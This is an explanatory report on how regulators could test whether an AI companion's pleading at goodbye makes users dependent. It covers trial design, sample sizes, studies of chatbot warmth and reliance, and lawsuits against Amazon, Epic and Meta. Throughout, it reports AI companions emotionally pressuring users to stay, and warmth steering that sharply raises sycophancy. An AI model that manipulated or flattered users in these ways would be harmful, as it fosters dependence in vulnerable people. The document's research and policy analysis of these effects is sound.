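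With 400 goodbyes, the enforcer can estimate the rate of pleading to within about five percentage points. If the companion pleads all 400 times, the enforcer can be 95% confident that the true rate is above 99%.

Two coders from outside the investigation then label each reply, using written definitions. They work separately and see neither the app's name nor the user's last message. The percentage of replies on which they agree is misleading, because two coders who each labelled 90% of replies as pleas at random would still agree 82% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement. It is 0 when coders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, and 0.8 is a common minimum. If the coders score lower, the enforcer should clarify the definitions and have them code a fresh sample. A third coder settles the remaining disputes, and the enforcer reports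 the rate both with and without the disputed replies.

Only the company can switch off the chatbot's plea to stay, so the experiment requires its cooperation or an order compelling it. The company removes the plea for a random group of users, who get an equally friendly goodbye, and changes nothing else. Since every user already sees the plea, the experiment exposes nobody to a new risk. The enforcer should decide in advance which outcomes to measure: whether users leave within a minute, how much time and money they spend over the following months, and whether they become dependent. Total time matters because a plea that prolongs one chat might shorten later ones. Users who delete the app are still counted in the group they were randomly assigned to.

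The sample size needed depends on the outcome being measured. Suppose 25% of users stay for more than a minute with the plea and 20% without it (invented figures). The enforcer would need about 1,100 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the difference between 3% and 2% dependence would take about 3,800 per group. With about 200 per group, as in the Jessie experiment, the enforcer would expect six dependent users against four, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

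Even 3,800 users per group leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the experiment found dependence rates of exactly 3% and 2%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points, or 3,000 to 17,000 extra dependent users across the whole app. With 21,000 per group, the range would narrow to between 7,000 and 13,000. The two groups together would still be only 4% of the app's users, and changing a setting for them costs the company little. How long the experiment must run depends on how quickly dependence develops, which trials of attachment and wellbeing would need to measure.

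If the company refuses and no court compels it, the enforcer can ask for the results of any comparisons the company has already run, or build a copy of the companion and recruit volunteers, as De Freitas and colleagues did. The enforcer can use a copy to test whether the plea delays people's exit, but probably not whether it makes them dependent, because few volunteers will spend months with a companion they did not choose.

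## Measuring attachment, dependence and wellbeing over time

To test whether a farewell plea makes people dependent, an enforcer needs a way to recognise dependence and a trial long enough for it to develop.

### Questionnaires, behaviour and logs

Psychologists already had well-tested questionnaires for loneliness, depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) used several, including an eight-question loneliness scale from UCLA. These scales let researchers compare chatbot users with other people. But the questions don't mention chatbots, so a bad score could just as well have another cause, such as a divorce.

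Measuring attachment to a chatbot requires its own questions. Kirk and colleagues measured what they called separation distress by asking people each week to rate, from 0 to 100, their agreement with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

Dependence scales use concepts from addiction research. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists three of the usual components: salience, when an activity dominates someone's thinking and behaviour; tolerance, when they need more of it for the same effect; and withdrawal, when they feel bad after stopping. None of the three is enough to show emotional dependence, which also involves harm or lost support. For example, a person can feel withdrawal when a good friend moves away. Somebody must also choose the score at which reliance becomes dependence, and a lower cutoff could easily raise the invented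 app's dependence rate from 2% to 10%.

Answers to questionnaires can be wrong because people misremember, want to please the researcher or don't like to admit that they miss a piece of software, so it is useful to check them against behaviour. At the end of their study, Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to their AI or finish at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned nothing extra, yet 44% did it. They had reported more separation distress, averaging 66 points against 36 for the others. Some may still have said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity.

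Company logs record time and spending without relying on anyone's memory, but they don't cover life outside the app. Someone who chats for five hours a day may have stopped seeing their friends, or may be housebound and have had no friends to begin with.

### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

Kirk and colleagues, from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran two trials with a total of 3,534 British adults. They used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model much smaller than the leading ones, and made it friendlier or colder with a "steering vector", a list of numbers added to the model's internal calculations while it composes a reply. They trained the vector on pairs of replies, one seeking a relationship and the other avoiding it. Adding the vector made the model joke, claim feelings and show interest in the user, and subtracting it made the model formal and distant. The trials used five settings,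 from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), with 0 as the model's ordinary manner.

An instruction such as "be friendly" would have been simpler than steering the model, but users can override instructions. When the researchers simulated users asking the chatbot to change its style, strongly steered versions barely changed, while versions that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale.

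In the larger trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the smaller trial, 1,506 people had one session and answered more questions about a month later. Within each trial, the researchers randomly assigned the warmth setting, the subject (personal and emotional matters or British policy) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. They did not randomly assign people to the trials, so comparisons between the two trials are weaker evidence than comparisons within each trial.

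The table compares the warm and cold settings in the four-week trial. The first eight rows are in points on scales from 0 to 100. The last two are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores normally vary.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Engaging, average over the month | +7.4 |
| Likeable, average over the month | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Separation distress | +6.04 |
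| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship later | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Social health | +0.04 (not significant) |

The warm versions led in engagement by 11 points at the first session but by only 4 at the twentieth. People grew tired of the warm chatbots and gradually came to like the cold ones more. The warm versions also improved people's mood slightly more right after a conversation, but that benefit shrank too.

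The 6.04-point difference in separation distress is between the warm and cold versions, not a rise over the month. Distress also rose by about 1.9 points a week across all settings, and somewhat faster in the warmer ones. But most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so part of it may be a reaction to the study ending.

Talking to a warm AI for a month had no measurable effect on people's psychosocial health. For emotional health, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, which makes a sizeable average benefit or harm unlikely. However, both groups talked to an AI every weekday, so the trial compares two conversational styles and doesn't test whether having a companion is better than having none. The participants were also paid adults from the general population, few of whom had ever used a dedicated companion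 app.

It is also unclear which part of the warmth caused the attachment. The steering vector changed many things at once, including how readily the model agreed with the user. In tests over a slightly wider range of settings, the rate of sycophantic answers rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest. Sycophancy may therefore have caused much of the attachment. An enforcer could use the trial to argue that a chatbot's manner affects attachment, but not that a farewell plea does.

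### Liking, wanting and the dose-response curve

Addiction researchers distinguish "liking", the pleasure of an experience, from "wanting", the drive to repeat it. The two usually go together, but a heavy gambler may want to play more and more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how likeable and engaging people found the chatbot, and wanting by separation distress. For 23% of participants, liking fell over the month while wanting rose. One more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who had emotional conversations with a warm chatbot instead of discussing policy with a cold one.

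Kirk and colleagues call the pattern a signal of dependency formation, which seems too strong for any one participant. They sorted people only by whether each trend went up or down, so even a one-point rise in sadness counts. Feeling sad at the end of the week is also different from craving. But the pattern does weaken a defence a company might offer under the American test, that users must benefit because they keep coming back.

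Attachment peaked at the moderate warmth setting of +0.5 and was lower at +1, where people seem to have found the chatbot off-putting. Engagement and the wish for future AI companionship also peaked at +0.5. Researchers call a graph of effect against intensity a dose-response curve.

Because of the shape of the curve, a limit on extreme warmth could backfire. A company that toned its chatbot down from +1 to +0.5 would comply with the limit but make its users more attached. The median model released in 2025 scored the equivalent of +0.28, so a ban aimed at the most extreme products would not affect most of the market.

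An enforcer who tests too few settings can also misread a curve like this. In the goodbye task, people said goodbye most often to the moderately warm version, but often to the coldest one as well, and the average for the warm versions did not differ significantly from the average for the cold ones. For the invented app, an experiment could compare pleading at every goodbye, at one in four, and never, since people may learn to ignore pleas that come every time. A statute should not specify +0.5, because the position of the peak depends on the model and the people in the trial.

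### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week trial, in which researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they chose. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

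The assigned conditions had no significant effect on these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever condition they were in. This finding is the most useful to critics of chatbots, but it doesn't show that heavy use caused the worse outcomes, because the study didn't randomise how much people used the chatbot. Those who were already struggling may have talked to it more.

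A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), shows how easily an analysis can lose the benefit of randomisation. It reports that voice was associated with better wellbeing after adjusting for how long people used ChatGPT. But usage time depends partly on whether people have voice or text, so randomisation no longer ensures that the groups are alike once only people with equal usage are compared. A company or an enforcer could exploit the same adjustment, which is a good reason to settle the analysis before seeing the data.

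### Where the 10.3% comes from

The policy paper *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 10.3% decrease in the preference for human support, a much-quoted figure that comes from the same trial of 981 people. The original analysis is in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose a human to talk to about personal issues, and separately whether they would choose an AI.

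| Assigned topic | Would choose a human | Would choose an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 82.6% → 72.3% | 31.6% → 43.2% |
| Free choice | 80.5% → 75.1% | 24.9% → 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 83.1% → 81.6% | 20.2% → 19.0% |

The fall was 10.3 percentage points in the group with personal topics and 1.5 points in the group without them, so personal topics might explain about 9 points. Participants answered separately about humans and AI, so someone who newly chose AI had not necessarily stopped choosing people.

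The groups also differed before the experiment began. In the personal group, 31.6% would already have chosen an AI, compared with 20.2% in the non-personal group, a larger gap than chance would normally produce. One possible reason is that the analysis covers only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. If people who disliked confiding in software were more likely to quit when they got personal topics, those who remained would look keener on AI from the start. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial AI preference and still found a significant difference, but this adjustment can't fully correct for people dropping out for different reasons.

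Even taken at face value, a changed preference is milder than dependence. It might be a loss for someone with good friends but a gain for someone with none. The chatbot was ordinary ChatGPT, with no instructions to be emotionally supportive, so a rule that covered this effect would apply to every general assistant. The policy paper argues that the law should cover general assistants and should limit what they remember between emotional conversations.

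The evidence for limiting chatbots' memory is thin. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory of earlier conversations made almost no difference to how much people liked the chatbot and mostly had no effect on other outcomes. The trial may have been too short for memory to matter, but a legislature that restricts it, as the proposed EU KIDS Act would for minors, is relying more on intuition than on trials.

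### Trials and surveys that point in different directions

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other, and blocked access to more than thirty services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also met more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment, among the 442 people who answered again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Mood and broader wellbeing did not change significantly.

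Most of these people used ChatGPT mainly for work and practical tasks. Some said that without it they asked friends or colleagues for help instead. Chatbots may add to loneliness without using any emotional tactic, by answering questions that people used to ask each other. This complicates effect-based regulation, because a rule that named loneliness alone could apply to a chatbot used only for practical tasks such as fixing spreadsheets.

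Evidence over longer periods comes mostly from surveys. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.ai users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who stayed heavily engaged had lower wellbeing, and spending less time with others in person statistically accounted for most of this link. The study is valuable because a year is long enough for dependence to develop. But nearly two thirds of the users did not return, and the researchers measured time with others and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so the link may instead reflect unhappy people withdrawing from their friends and then turning to a chatbot.

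PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness study finds* describes a panel survey in which people who felt more isolated used chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and those who increased their use then tended to feel even more isolated. This supports the worry that isolation and chatbot use reinforce each other, though without random assignment something else could be driving both.

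Other trials found no effect or a benefit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people, some of them to a companion chatbot. After 21 days, they found no significant effect on social health or relationships. Even with two equal groups, a trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it were at least about 0.4 standard deviations, four times the effect in the deactivation trial. The result therefore rules out a dramatic change, but the trial could have missed a modest one.

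The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a six-week study in which a companion designed for wellness improved college students' emotional and general wellbeing, compared with students who did not get the app. It also cites an experiment in which daily texting with an AI companion reduced loneliness, but less than texting with a randomly chosen human peer did. Participants paired with a peer had met that peer briefly in person, so the comparison was not quite equal.

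An AI companion may well be better than nothing and worse than a friend. If so, whether it helps or harms a user depends on which it replaces, and that differs from person to person. Choice may matter too. In Shi and colleagues' shorter experiments, people rated five minutes of support from an AI above five minutes from a human stranger only if they had already wanted an AI.

### Finding emotional reliance in company data

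OpenAI can study far more people than any university, and Phang and colleagues analysed over 3 million ChatGPT conversations from late 2024 without anyone reading them. They wrote 25 classifiers, each a prompt used to have a language model check for one emotional sign and answer yes, no or unsure. Five broad classifiers check a whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and possible dependence. If any of these gets a positive result, narrower classifiers check for specific signs, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling them "honey".

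The researchers checked each classifier against a small set of examples and found that the results correlated with users' survey answers. They present the results as descriptions of how groups of users behave, and expect mistakes about individual conversations. In their analysis of the MIT trial, one message marked positive was enough to flag the whole conversation, so long conversations were more likely to be flagged by mistake. A classifier that wrongly flagged one message in a hundred would flag 63% of hundred-message conversations. The researchers ran a separate analysis to adjust for this, and on the wider platform they judged each conversation as a whole. They analysed only English conversations.

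MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reports that the vast majority of conversations showed no emotional engagement. A small number of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional engagement that did occur. To find such users, Phang and colleagues selected people who ranked among the top 1,000 on a given day by number of voice messages. In a survey, these users were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, though most did not.

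Estimates of emotional use vary with what researchers count. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. In their own sample, such topics made up 3.2% of conversations. Shi and colleagues, drawing on company reports, put emotional support at about 3% of interactions with ChatGPT and Claude. None of these figures measures dependence or the share of users involved, since the same percentage could come from one person having three hundred emotional conversations or three hundred people having one each.

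An enforcer should therefore ask a company for rates per user as well as per message, and for the classifier's prompts and error rates. The company's figures could show that heavy reliance rises when the plea is on, but not, on their own, that those users had lost friends or become ill. Classifying users' loneliness also creates sensitive data, which the company could use to decide whom to sell to.

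### How many people a trial needs

The estimate of about 3,800 people per group for the invented app comes from the usual formula for comparing two percentages:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of people per group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, meaning that if the plea had no effect, the trial would still report one 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The square brackets hold the random variation in the two groups. With the invented figures:

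n = 7.84 × [0.03 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.98] ÷ 0.01² ≈ 3,800

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Dropouts increase the number further. If only 39% of those who enrolled supplied usable data, as in the MIT trial, the enforcer would have to enrol nearly 10,000 people per group, and would still have to consider why the others left.

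When a harm is severe but rare, a trial can quickly require too many people to be feasible. Suppose the plea doubles the yearly risk of a suicide attempt from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 (invented figures). Across a million users, that is 100 additional attempts a year. Detecting the increase would take about 235,000 people per group, or nearly half the app's users in total. If the risk instead rose from 1 to 2 in 100,000, the trial would need about 2.35 million people per group, more than twice the app's total users.

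A trial that reports no suicide attempts is only weak evidence that a chatbot is safe in that respect. If none occurs among 1,000 people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. A law that demanded a statistically significant trial result for every kind of harm would in practice exempt the worst kinds. For those, an enforcer has to rely on individual cases, records covering all users, or milder and more common effects that plausibly lead to the severe harm.

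A study needs fewer people when it measures a score rather than a yes-or-no outcome. Detecting an average difference of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,600 people per group, and detecting 0.2 takes about 400. That is why Kirk and colleagues could compare five settings with roughly 400 people in each. But an average score doesn't show how many people became dependent.

### Small averages and vulnerable users

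A result is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce it, but it is clinically significant only if the change is big enough to matter to someone's health or life. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed policy. That difference was statistically significant, but it would move a typical person only from the 50th percentile to about the 48th, a change too small for a doctor to notice. The 6.04 points of separation distress are harder to judge, because nobody has established how many points on that scale amount to harm.

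A company could be right that an average effect is small and still miss a serious problem. Suppose that dependence scores follow a bell curve, that the top 2% count as dependent, and that the plea raises everybody's score by 0.17 standard deviations. Most users would feel no difference, but the share above the cutoff would rise from 2% to 3%, adding 10,000 people in the invented app.

The same 10,000 could also come from a small group. Suppose 5% of users are vulnerable, perhaps because of a recent bereavement, and the plea raises dependence among them from 10% to 30% but doesn't affect anyone else. The average across all users still rises by only one percentage point, but a trial limited to vulnerable users would need about 60 people per group instead of 3,800.

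The law might treat these two situations differently. If the plea affects everyone slightly, the natural remedy is to remove it for everyone. If it badly affects only one group, the company could propose to switch it off for that group alone, provided it can identify them without invading their privacy.

Finding the affected group is difficult because researchers who test enough groups will find an apparent effect by chance. If they test twenty groups in which the plea has no effect, they should expect one significant result at the 5% level. An enforcer should name the groups before the trial starts and repeat any surprising result with new people. The company should have to do the same before it claims that only a few fragile users are at risk.

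## Evidence that courts and regulators accepted about apps and social media

An experiment with thousands of users can show whether an AI's pleas to stay when they say goodbye make them dependent, but courts rarely have such evidence. In 2026 two American juries still found against social media companies, and a judge held that Meta's platforms had contributed to a mental health crisis among teenagers. The evidence in these cases was mostly internal documents, survey data and testimony. Several of the largest cases were settled without a ruling on whether the product had the alleged effect.

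### Unwanted charges at Amazon and Epic Games

The best-known American cases on dark patterns are about money. In 2023 the FTC sued Amazon for enrolling people in Prime, its paid membership, without their informed consent and then making it hard to cancel. To prove injury, the agency had to show that customers paid for something they had not knowingly agreed to buy. The charges appeared on card statements, so the agency did not have to measure anyone's feelings.

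Much of the evidence came from Amazon itself. Staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem, and the FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options in it. One internal message described unwanted subscriptions as "an unspoken cancer". The FTC also alleged that managers slowed or rejected clearer designs because they would have cost the company money.

In September 2025, days before the trial, a federal judge decided only a small part of the case against Amazon, ruling that the company had broken a law on online subscriptions by taking people's billing details before disclosing the terms. The judge based this on the order of the screens, without deciding whether they had misled anybody. A jury was due to consider whether customers had consented, but Amazon settled for $2.5 billion in the first week of the trial, while maintaining that it had followed the law.

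The Amazon Prime settlement used click data to decide who would get refunds. Customers who had joined through the disputed pages and then hardly used Prime's benefits qualified automatically, since low use suggests they never wanted the membership. The same method would fail for a companion app, because its dependent users are probably among its heaviest, and the company could present their long sessions as proof of satisfaction.

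Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, agreed in 2022 to pay $245 million in refunds over a button layout that led players to buy items by accident, for instance while waking the game from sleep mode. The FTC cited more than a million complaints about unwanted charges and repeated warnings from employees. It also alleged that Epic used internal testing to make its cancellation and refund features harder to find.

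Complaints are good evidence of unwanted charges but weaker evidence of emotional harm. A customer knows the amount of a charge and who took it, whereas someone who stays up late with an AI companion may blame only themselves.

A second FTC action against Epic dealt more directly with emotional harm. Fortnite's voice and text chat was on by default and connected children and teenagers with strangers. The FTC alleged that this was unfair because it exposed them to bullying, threats and psychological trauma. Employees had urged the company since 2017 to make voice chat optional. Epic also settled this case, which was mainly about children's privacy, so no court decided whether the trauma was a "substantial injury".

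Courts have ruled on financial injury. In an earlier FTC case against Amazon over children's in-app purchases, a federal judge held in 2016 that billing parents without their consent was unfair. The judge counted the time parents spent pursuing refunds as part of the injury, but lost time is a very different harm from loneliness.

### How the New Mexico jury reached $375 million

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, alleging that the company's design choices and deceptive statements had exposed children to harms including sexual exploitation (New Mexico Department of Justice, *State of New Mexico v. Meta*, 2026). State investigators had set up decoy accounts that appeared to belong to children aged 14 or younger, and recorded the sexual material and messages from adults that reached those accounts.

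A decoy account is a form of audit. It can show what a platform sends to an account with a child's profile, but not how a real child would react, because an adult investigator runs it. This limitation mattered less in the first part of this case, because the jury had to compare Meta's public claims about safety with the risks on its platforms.

In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the judge told jurors to count violations by deciding how many people under 18 in the state used the platform because they were not properly informed of the alleged risks, or would not have used it if they had been. The jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, or $375 million in total.

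Each violation therefore consisted of a young person being on the platform. The jury did not have to find that any of the 75,000 was depressed or had met a predator. The question resembles the European consumer test, which also depends on a changed decision.

The jury's figure is an estimate, because nobody can observe how many teenagers would have stayed away after a proper warning. It equals about 38% of the 195,453 people aged 13 to 17 who used Instagram in New Mexico in March 2024, though it could also include Facebook users and people who used Instagram in other years.

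Under a similar law, the invented app could face penalties for far more people than its plea had harmed. Suppose the company knew that the plea made some users dependent and hid this, and that one user in twenty (another invented figure) would have left if told. The company would then have committed 50,000 violations, although the plea made only 10,000 people dependent. It could defeat the claim by warning users honestly, but that would not necessarily reduce the dependence.

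### What persuaded the New Mexico judge

In the second part of the case, a three-week trial without a jury, New Mexico claimed that Meta had created a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the general public. The state had to show that the harm affected the whole community and that Meta was a substantial contributing cause. Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled for the state on August 6, 2026.

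The judge relied heavily on Meta's own documents when considering design. A diagram in a 2020 presentation had arrows leading from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" and from there to "Less Time Spent". Witnesses described a 2018 internal report that called autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications "addictive-like". A 2020 summary of research on adolescents described teenagers as very vulnerable because they are driven mainly by emotion, novelty and reward.

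These documents are strong evidence of what Meta wanted and knew, but weaker evidence of harm. The diagram suggests that notifications increase use, which Meta was well placed to know, but more use is not in itself an injury. Another presentation, from 2022, reported that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used the app at times likely to displace sleep. These figures show how common the problems were among users, but they don't show that Instagram caused them.

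To prove that connection, the state relied on experts including Zachary Ward, a specialist in health and decision science. Ward analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico's students and adjusted for other influences the survey recorded. He concluded that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern they would not have had without social media. Among children with any mental health concern, the share was 21%.

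This kind of calculation attributes any difference that remains after the adjustments to social media. As with the surveys of chatbot users, the 21% is too high if unhappiness leads to heavier use, or if something the survey didn't measure causes both. An economist called by Meta criticised the analysis, but the judge found that the economist's own presentation of the data was incomplete and thought Ward's work was more thorough.

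Three other experts for Meta testified that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health problems. The judge considered that approach too restrictive and preferred to look at the evidence as a whole. That evidence included population trends, studies that followed adolescents over time, and experiments in which people felt less lonely and depressed after cutting back on social media. A child psychiatrist testified that social media played a significant role in the conditions of about 30% of the children at a New Mexico clinic.

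The judge was right not to demand certainty, which civil courts do not require. But looking at the evidence as a whole has a weakness, because ten surveys that confuse cause and effect in the same way are not much better than one. The experiments avoid that problem if they assign people at random, but they test giving up social media altogether, so they cannot show which feature caused the harm.

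The 21% also covers all social media. More American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok every day than use Instagram, and criminals who blackmail children with nude images mainly use Snapchat. Much of the evidence of a link to Meta came from school staff. An assistant secretary of education testified that when superintendents complain about social media, "it is typically Instagram". The psychologist Jean Twenge testified that Meta's platforms in particular were a substantial contributing factor.

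The New Mexico First Judicial District Court found it enough that Meta's platforms were a "significant link" to the harm, even if they were not its only or largest cause. The judge accepted that poverty, violence and family trouble also damage young people's mental health, but applied a rule from injury law that a defendant must take victims as it finds them. By the same reasoning, the maker of the invented app could not defend the app's plea by saying that it hurt only recently bereaved users.

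The judge also supported the finding with an inference from the design itself, which doesn't depend on Ward's percentages. The judge reasoned that features that quantify popularity and encourage use at all hours would, as a "highly probable result", increase anxiety, depression and sleep deprivation among teenagers. This inference is persuasive for notifications at two in the morning, which obviously make some people lose sleep. It would be much less persuasive for a farewell plea, because few people would find it obvious that such a plea, which delays users by less than a minute, makes them emotionally dependent.

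### Why a state can win where a user would lose

An individual child would not have won a case with Ward's 21%, because most children with a mental health concern would have had one anyway. A single user of the invented app would not win with its statistics for the same reason. New Mexico could use Ward's figure because it sued over the total burden on its schools, hospitals and police.

A state that sued over the invented app would have a different problem, the app's small size. If all its million users were American and spread evenly across the country, about 6,000 would live in New Mexico, and the plea would have made about 60 of them dependent. A judge would be unlikely to call that a burden on the whole community. A public nuisance claim is therefore more realistic against a general assistant with hundreds of millions of users than against most companion apps.

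### What the judge ordered

The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. The state's expert had proposed fifteen years of spending, but the judge allowed five because a longer plan would have covered harms that do not yet exist. The judge reduced the amount further because other companies share the blame.

For five years, Meta must also change its products for users under 18 in New Mexico:

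- **Notifications:** None between 10 pm and 7 am, or during school hours in term time, with exceptions for messages from people the user is connected to and for urgent alerts.
- **Like counts:** Hidden unless a parent agrees to show them.
- **Time:** No more than 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram.
- **Chatbots:** No romantic or sexualised interactions with Meta's AI chatbots.

The judge did not restrict infinite scroll, autoplay or the recommendation algorithms, despite finding that they help make use addictive. One reason was that restrictions might conflict with laws protecting speech and platforms. Another was that the order would bind Meta but not its competitors. The features the judge restricted most strictly were therefore not the ones with the strongest evidence against them.

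The judge gave no calculation for the time limit, which works out to three hours a day. It would affect only very heavy users, such as the 1% of New Mexico's teenagers who spent at least 290 minutes a day on Facebook alone. The chatbot order is also not based on any measured effect. An expert had testified about how users could misuse the chatbots, and the judge was impatient with Meta's "exasperated surprise" that teenagers did not use them as intended.

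New Mexico had also asked for a monitor to supervise Meta. The judge refused because the state's proposed standards were vague, and chose requirements that anyone could check. So a finding about effects led mostly to orders about design. The same approach would suit a companion app. An enforcer could prove once that the plea causes dependence and then obtain an order to remove it. That order would be far easier to police than one to keep dependence below some percentage.

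### One woman's case in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles trial concerned a single plaintiff, Kaley, a 20-year-old Californian who said she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, and that compulsive use contributed to her depression and to a distorted view of her body. On March 25, 2026, a jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Meta owes 70% of the total, and YouTube's owner, Google, owes the rest. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports that the claim included a failure to warn her of the risks.

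The companies had a serious alternative explanation for Kaley's problems. Her medical records indicated emotional and physical abuse at home, and her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. If she had needed to prove that the apps were the only or main cause, this evidence might well have defeated her case.

But the jury had to decide only whether her use of the apps was a "substantial factor" in her difficulties. In California that means more than a remote or trivial cause, and a harm can have several such causes. Abuse at home and compulsive use of the apps could therefore both have caused her depression. They could also be connected, since a child who is unhappy at home has more reason to look for approval online.

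Jurors heard from therapists, engineers, executives and Kaley, who described running to the school bathroom to check her likes. Her lawyers showed them a Meta document about winning over teenagers that contained the phrase "we must bring them in as tweens". According to another memo, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although the minimum age was 13.

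The memos probably made it easier to award punitive damages, which punish a company for especially bad conduct. They contain nothing about Kaley's depression. The evidence about that was her testimony and the opinions of witnesses who discussed her health. Juries do not give reasons, so nobody can say which evidence persuaded this one. The verdict shows that a jury could be persuaded about one user, but it does not measure how Instagram affects teenagers in general.

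Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied Google and Meta a new trial on June 9, according to Insurance Journal (2026). She noted that jurors were repeatedly told not to consider content, The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026) reports. That instruction is difficult to follow because features such as beauty filters and like counts affect people partly through the pictures they are attached to.

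Kaley's lawyers report in Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Upholds Historic $6M Verdict Against Meta and Google* that the judge affirmed Instagram's design as a substantial factor in her harm. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The lawsuit was a test case for about 2,000 similar ones pending at the time of the verdict. Other juries will hear different medical histories, though, so a plaintiff with the same memos but a weaker personal story could easily lose.

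### Meta's $17 billion settlement

On August 26, 2026, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) puts the payments at up to $17.1 billion and reports that Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. New Mexico, which already had its judgment, is not among the 47.

The states had alleged that Meta designed features that drive compulsive use by children and teenagers, and misled families about the risks. California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms for users under 18:

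| | Under the settlement | If other platforms agree to similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit, unless a parent lifts it | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Overnight block, unless a parent lifts it | Midnight to 6 am | 10 pm to 7 am |
| Notifications blocked by default | 10 pm to 7 am, and 8 am to 3 pm during the school year | No change listed |

Meta must also stop offering filters that imitate cosmetic surgery to these users, let them choose a non-personalised feed, and give an independent auditor broad access to its information.

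These terms are stricter than New Mexico's in some respects, and the payments are much larger, but the settlement is much weaker evidence because no jury considered whether Instagram's features had harmed anyone. The trial began on August 18 with the claims of four states. The parties settled in its second week (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*). The head of Instagram had only just started testifying, according to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

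A federal judge signed the agreement on the day the parties filed it, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The judge's signature makes Meta's promises enforceable, but it is not a ruling that the states' allegations were true. A company may pay to avoid a worse verdict, years of bad publicity or more testimony from its executives, even if it thinks it would probably win. Calvert describes such settlements as compromises in which neither side gets everything it wanted.

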